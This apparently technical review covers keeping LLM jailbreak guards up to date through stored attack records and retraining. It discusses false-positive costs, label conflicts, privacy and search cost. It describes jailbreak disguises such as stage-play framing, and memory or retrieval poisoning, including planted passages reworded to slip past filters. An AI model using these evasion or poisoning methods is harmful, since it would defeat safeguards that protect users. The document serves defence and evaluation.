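DARWIN-Guard also got better at catching attacks it had never trained on. Qi and colleagues set aside 30 strategies that worked differently from those in training and applied them to 100 harmful requests. The share that got past the guard fell from 54% to 26% as the training attacker's pool grew from 50 strategies to 200, but only to 49% when the pool stayed at 50. Training against many kinds of disguise seems to help the guard catch new kinds, a benefit that is harder to get by searching for similar records.

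### Retraining on attacks alone

A guard can also lose its ability to recognise harmless prompts. Yang and colleagues updated their guards with attacks but no harmless examples. After full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, the guard caught every held-out attack, but its F1 on ordinary prompts was only 80%.

That score is almost what a guard would get by blocking everything. The test had 640 unsafe prompts and 314 safe ones. Blocking them all would give a recall of 1 and a precision of 640/954, or 0.67, for an F1 of 80.3%. The fully fine-tuned guard scored between 80.0% and 80.1% for all ten attacks, so it may have blocked nearly every prompt. With LoRA, F1 stayed at about 85%, only about five points above blocking everything.

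DARWIN-Guard's training data contain nine harmless prompts for every harmful one. Half of the harmless prompts use the same disguises as the attacks, such as a stage play or a strange format, so the guard has to learn that a disguise doesn't make a request harmful. It let through 80% of the harmless prompts from JailbreakBench that resemble harmful ones. That figure fell to 59% when Qi and colleagues left the disguised harmless prompts out of the training data, and to 25% when they left out all the harmless prompts. The guard caught more attacks in both cases, but Qi and colleagues suspect that it had just become more likely to block prompts in general.

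SESG's results show that training on mistakes alone is also risky. The system normally keeps every example that the current guard gets wrong or is unsure about, then adds some easy ones. When Ming and colleagues left out the easy examples for two threats, gambling and role-play, F1 was 90.1% and 89.4%, about nine points lower than with the usual mixture.

Many records in a knowledge base are likely to be mistakes of this kind, because operators add them after a guard has failed. An operator who later retrains on those records also needs to include ordinary prompts, old attacks, and harmless prompts written in the same style as the new attacks.

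### Storing first and retraining later

An operator can do both by storing a new attack as soon as staff have confirmed it, then using it in the next round of retraining. The benefit depends on how long retraining takes and how many related attacks the stored records block in the meantime. If attackers send *a* related prompts per hour, the number that storage stops is

a · b · (T_retrain − T_store),

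where *b* is the share of those prompts that the records block, and the two times run from the discovery of the attack.

Suppose attackers send 100 prompts an hour, and stored examples take three hours to go live, then block half of the attacks that follow. If retraining the guard takes 16 hours, as with SESG, 1,600 attacks get through in that time without the stored examples and 950 with them. If retraining takes 65 hours, the midpoint of Sangfor's old manual range, 6,500 get through without them and 3,400 with them. The examples stop 650 attacks in the first case and 3,100 in the second, so they help most when operators retrain slowly.

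The share of attacks that the records block is the most uncertain part of this calculation. It could be close to 100% for copies of a fixed template and close to zero for a new cipher. Peng and colleagues tested each defence separately, so their results don't show how much a store would add to a regularly retrained guard.

The simplest way to combine a neighbour vote with a trained guard is to run both and block a prompt if either flags it. This would also combine their false positives. If the guard wrongly blocks 1% of harmless prompts and the vote wrongly blocks 2%, together they would wrongly block between 2% and 3%, depending on how much their mistakes overlap.

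The extra false positives can be temporary. After retraining the guard, the operator can switch off the new records and test the guard alone on the stored attacks and their variants. If the guard catches them, the operator can delete the records that were blocking harmless prompts and keep the attacks as a test for later versions.

Neither adding examples nor retraining helps the first victim of a new attack. Peng and colleagues warn that rapid response may be inadequate when a single answer can cause serious harm. It's better suited to cases where misuse takes many exchanges, or where attackers first try a new jailbreak on minor requests, because the operator then has time to notice.

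## What does it take to run and maintain the knowledge base?

A person can add a record in seconds, but a bad one may let attacks through or block legitimate prompts until someone finds it. Most maintenance work therefore goes into checking records before they go live and removing those that turn out to be wrong or out of date.

### From a report to a live record

SESG, the system that updates Sangfor's guard, relies on retraining, but it has to confirm threats, check labels and test updates much as the operator of a knowledge base would. *MEMBRANE* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard whose records each pair the conditions for blocking a request with the conditions for allowing a similar harmless one. Microsoft's *Custom categories* describes a commercial service where customers define their own forbidden content. The standard version trains a model, which can take several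 hours. The rapid version uses embedding search and a small classifier, and according to Microsoft's *Custom categories (rapid)* it needs no training step.

None of these accounts covers every step for a knowledge base, so I inferred some of the procedure below using engineering judgment. Suppose a user reports that a chatbot wrote a working poison recipe into the dialogue of a stage play.

| Step | What happens to the stage-play attack | Basis |
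|---|---|---|
| Confirm | A reviewer repeats the prompt and checks that the answer is harmful | Ming and colleagues require human confirmation |
| Label | The reviewer marks it unsafe and notes which policy rule it breaks | Ming and colleagues check labels; noting the rule is inference |
| Remove duplicates | A program drops repeated copies | Choi and colleagues; Microsoft, for its trained version |
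| Add near-matches | The reviewer adds harmless scenes that involve poison | Ming and colleagues; Choi and colleagues |
| Test | The operator reruns old attacks and ordinary prompts | Ming and colleagues test older threats; the ordinary prompts are inference |
| Publish | The operator directs traffic to a new version of the store | Inference |
| Roll back | The operator returns to the old version if the new one causes trouble | Ming and colleagues, for retrained models; inference for stores |

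Prompts near the boundary between safe and unsafe need the most careful labeling. Ming and colleagues say that asking only whether a prompt is harmful is too coarse to separate gambling instructions from a discussion of gambling's dangers. SESG therefore generates judging instructions for each threat, uses them to check the labels, and keeps them in case the threat returns. For the stage play, the instruction might be to label dialogue unsafe if a reader could follow it to make the poison.

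Duplicates take up places in the vote, so ten copies of one attack can fill ten of the 13 places for any nearby prompt. MEMBRANE uses an ordinary program to check for duplicates, and the program also rejects records that are badly formed or would take the store over its size limit. If two near-copies have different labels, the program should send both to a reviewer instead of deleting one.

For a new jailbreak technique, SESG requires 20% to 30% of the harmless examples to be close to the boundary between harmful and harmless. For a new harmful subject, it requires all of them to be close, because unrelated harmless text would let the guard classify by subject alone. In a neighbour vote, the position of the harmless records matters more than their share of the knowledge base. For example, one safe scene about poisoned tea will help the guard judge the drama student's request more than a hundred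 safe soup recipes will.

Choi and colleagues provide some evidence that pairing helps. On AgentHarm, a set of tasks for AI agents, MEMBRANE refused 7% to 14% of harmless tasks, compared with 28% to 53% for other guards with growing stores. The harmless tasks are counterparts of harmful ones, so refusals should be much rarer in ordinary traffic. MEMBRANE also uses a language model to discard irrelevant records before the guard classifies the input, which may account for part of the difference.

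A saved version of the store should include everything that affects the verdict. For kNNGuard, that is the records, the blocking threshold, and the means, standard deviations and layer weights calculated from the bank. The operator can also group records by incident, as Microsoft's rapid service does, and then withdraw one bad update without losing the good ones that followed it.

### How many harmless prompts an update can block

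Suppose a service receives one million prompts a day and 0.1% of them are attacks, which means 1,000 attacks and 999,000 harmless prompts. If an update raises the false positive rate by one percentage point, the guard blocks 9,990 more harmless prompts a day. If the same update raises the share of attacks caught from 80% to 90%, the guard stops 100 more attacks a day, or one for about every 100 additional harmless prompts it blocks.

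A small regression test can't rule out such an update. If the new version blocks none of 300 randomly chosen harmless prompts that the old one allowed, the share of harmless prompts blocked could still have risen by as much as one percentage point, at 95% confidence. With 3,000 prompts and no new blocks, the limit falls to 0.1 points, or about 1,000 harmless prompts a day.

SESG's test was designed for a different purpose and would be too loose for this one. SESG releases a new version if F1 reaches at least 95% on the new threat and falls by no more than five points on any earlier threat. A guard that catches 98% of attacks and blocks 2% of harmless prompts has an F1 of 98% on a test with equal numbers of each. If its false positive rate rises to 12.7%, F1 falls to 93%, which is just within the limit. On the service above, the guard would then block about 107,000 more harmless prompts a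 day. An operator should therefore set a separate limit on false positives, measured on ordinary traffic.

A neighbour vote makes some of this testing easier, because a new record affects only prompts near it. The operator can search recent traffic for the prompts closest to the new record and review those first. The operator can also run the new version alongside the old one for a day without acting on the new verdicts, then check the prompts where the two disagree. With kNNGuard, checking nearby prompts isn't enough, because each new record also changes the scaling for every prompt.

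### How records go wrong

Reviewers often disagree about borderline prompts, as Chen and colleagues note, so a store with several reviewers will probably contain nearly identical prompts with opposite labels. In a neighbour vote, such a pair can make the verdict depend on tiny changes in wording. Suppose an attack is at distance 0.06 from an unsafe record, 0.04 from a safe near-copy of it and 0.25 from another safe record. With inverse-distance weights, the attack scores 0.36 and passes. If a slight rewording swaps the first two distances, the attack scores 0.55 and the guard blocks it.

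A program can list every close pair of prompts with opposite labels, but a person has to decide what to do with each pair. If the two prompts should have the same label, one record is mislabeled. If both labels are correct, as with the drama student's scene and the recipe, both records should stay. In that case, the embedding model separates the prompts poorly, and a language model that reads the text is more likely to classify such prompts correctly.

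Records can also become outdated when the policy changes. If a health company starts to allow general wellness advice, old records that label such advice unsafe will continue to block it. Class-RAG's records have no field for the policy version, the date or the reviewer. An operator who adds those fields can find all the records that depend on a changed rule and review them together, along with their stored explanations.

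Stored prompts may contain personal data, such as a name or diagnosis. Chang and colleagues say that GuardrailAgent can run without keeping any prompts or answers, and that when it learns from feedback it keeps only summaries or embeddings. But elsewhere in the paper they describe saving the missed prompt itself in the prompt store.

Keeping only embeddings gives limited privacy protection. Anyone who has the embedding and the same embedding model can embed a guess, such as a sentence about a particular person's illness, and see whether the two match. Discarding the text also makes maintenance harder, because a reviewer can't check the label and a language model can't use the record as an example. It is often better to replace personal details with invented ones before storing the prompt, then check that the edited record still blocks the attack.

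### When an attacker can add records

A store that learns from live traffic gives users some influence over its contents. GuardrailAgent's feedback adds only prompts it classifies as attacks, so a malicious user could make the guard block legitimate prompts but couldn't add a record labeled safe to help an attack get through. A system that also learned from users' complaints about wrongful blocks would face both risks.

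The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) separates attacks that exploit records already in a store from attacks on the process that adds them. Most of the evidence on both kinds of attack comes from stores that supply facts to question-answering systems or memories to agents, so it applies only indirectly to guards.

A few malicious records can have a large effect. *TRIS* (2026) cites earlier work in which a handful of planted passages dominated the search results. In its own tests on three question sets, planted passages produced the attacker's chosen answer 67%, 87% and 64% of the time, and layers of filtering cut this to 3%, 14% and 4%. When the attacker reworded the passages to avoid the filters, they still worked 32% of the time on one set. An extra consistency check reduced that to 15% but added 16 to 19 seconds per query, which is far too long for an input guard.

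A planted record doesn't always mislead a language model that reads it. *MEMSAD* (2026) tested an agent with a memory of 1,000 entries. The search returned one attack's planted entries every time, but GPT-4o-mini acted on them in only 20% of cases. A neighbour vote doesn't evaluate the records it retrieves, so a planted record affects the score whenever the search returns it. Class-RAG's classifier might resist a planted safe record, since it still made most of its correct blocks when Chen and colleagues reversed every label in the library.

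Choi and colleagues report that poisoning the memory of MEMBRANE, a guard, changed the attack success rate by less than one percentage point. That rate doesn't count harmless requests that the poisoned guard refuses, and such refusals may be the more likely effect if the planted records are unsafe.

Checking records before they enter the store usually takes less work than checking them after each search, because it happens once per record instead of once per prompt. Ming and colleagues keep human confirmation partly because, they say, it makes SESG "hard to poison". *MEMSAD* describes marking trusted entries with a watermark, a statistical pattern in their wording, and rejecting entries without it. A guard's records should keep an attack's original wording, so a reviewer's digital signature on each record would probably work better. The operator could also limit how many records come from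 one user's account.

Filtering documents after the search can also cause problems in a guard. *GuardRAG* (2026) groups similar retrieved documents and removes suspicious groups, without extra calls to a language model. It works less well when the search returns only a few planted documents, and it can remove harmless documents that closely resemble one another. Operators often fill a guard's store with many variants of one attack, so the filter might remove the records needed to block that attack. *RAGuard* (2026) uses a different check that needs one more language model run than the number of retrieved documents, so four documents would require five runs.

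### Storage and search

The knowledge base needs little storage. One million embeddings of 768 numbers, at four bytes per number, take up 3.07 gigabytes, which fits in an ordinary laptop's memory. The prompt text and the index (the structure the search program uses to find records) need additional space.

kNNGuard's records are much larger because each includes hidden states from nine layers. With Qwen3.5-4B, a record has 9 × 2,560 numbers from the language model and 384 from the sentence encoder, or 23,424 in all. One million of them would take up about 94 gigabytes. A bank of 100 takes up less than ten megabytes.

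An exact search compares the new prompt with every record. With one million records of 768 numbers each, that takes 768 million multiplications per prompt. The computer also has to read all 3.07 gigabytes from memory, which takes about 31 milliseconds at 100 gigabytes per second. A service that receives one million prompts a day averages about 12 per second, so one server could keep up. It could handle busy periods by comparing several prompts during each pass through the records.

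Approximate search avoids most of these comparisons. One method sorts the records into groups in advance and calculates each group's average embedding. Suppose one million records form 1,000 groups of equal size. The search compares the prompt with the 1,000 averages, picks the ten nearest groups and checks the 10,000 records inside them. It makes 11,000 comparisons instead of a million.

An approximate search sometimes misses a close record because the record lies just inside a group that the search didn't check. This hardly matters for a common attack, which has many similar records nearby, but for a new attack the missed record may be the only one that would have blocked it. The operator can keep recent records in a small separate store, search that store exactly and combine the results with those from the main search. The regression test should use the same approximate search as the live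 guard, because an exact search could find a record that the live guard will miss.

Most operators probably won't need approximate search. Class-RAG's largest library had 8,741 records, and Azov and colleagues' store had about 65,000. With 768-dimensional embeddings, an exact search of even the larger one would take only about 50 million multiplications.

### Changing the embedding model

An operator who changes the embedding model has to embed every stored prompt again. Each model maps text to numbers differently, so embeddings from different models aren't comparable even if they're the same length. When Ronchetti replaced kNNGuard's sentence encoder, the embeddings grew from 384 numbers to 1,024, so the distance formula couldn't compare old embeddings with new ones.

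The new model also needs a new test and a new threshold. With Gemma-4-E4B-it, Ronchetti's replacement raised the AUROC of the combined score on short harmful-content prompts from 0.746 to 0.790, but it lowered accuracy on long ones. The safest approach is to build a second store with the new model, compare the two on the same prompts, and keep the old one until the comparison shows that the new one is good enough. The operator can build the second store only if they have kept the text of the records.

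kNNGuard's hidden states raise the same problem more often. They depend on the language model and on the instruction in front of each prompt, so changing a few words of that instruction means processing the whole bank again.

### Search time and model time

In most of these systems, the language model takes far more time than the search. A model with eight billion weights does roughly eight billion multiplications for each token it reads. Reading 100 extra tokens takes about 800 billion multiplications, around a thousand times as many as an exact search of one million records.

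Storing more examples adds much less computation than retrieving more. If an operator doubles Class-RAG's library, the classifier still receives four examples and its prompt stays about the same length. If the operator retrieves eight examples instead of four, the prompt gains four more stored prompts, labels and explanations. Explanations are limited to 50 words each in the instructions for writing them, so they alone could add 200 words to every classification.

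Chang and colleagues report that an average input check in GuardrailAgent uses 8,500 input tokens and 1,600 output tokens and takes 6.8 seconds. They attribute most of that time to communication with the outside service that runs the model, so a faster search would do little to shorten it.

kNNGuard's language model reads the prompt once and writes nothing, which probably helps explain why kNNGuard was 2.7 and ten times as fast as the two Nemotron guards that Abdelfattah and colleagues compared it with. Its search is a negligible part of the 47 milliseconds per prompt. With a bank of 100 and Qwen3.5-4B, the search takes about 2.3 million multiplications, while the model needs roughly 200 billion to read a prompt of 50 tokens. The choice of language model will therefore affect kNNGuard's speed much more than the number of records, unless the bank becomes very large.

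An operator that runs the main model on its own hardware could save even that time by reusing the hidden states the model computes when it reads the prompt. This is difficult because kNNGuard uses an instruction that the main model wouldn't normally read. Mindgard, the Abdelfattah team's company, says the instruction is optional, but leaving it out may make safe and unsafe prompts harder to separate.

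Building the bank is also quick. Abdelfattah and colleagues built the recommended bank of 100 prompts in 7.95 seconds. A bank of 13,854 prompts took 6.89 minutes, whereas fine-tuning the same model with LoRA took 6.97 hours. Their abstract describes bank construction as several orders of magnitude faster than preparing established guardrails. In these timings, the larger bank was about 60 times as fast to build as the fine-tuned model, and only the 100-prompt bank, which contains far less data, was more than 3,000 times as fast. Neither bank's time includes finding and labelling the prompts. If a reviewer spends one minute on each, labelling 100 prompts takes an hour and 40 minutes, which makes the eight seconds of computation negligible.
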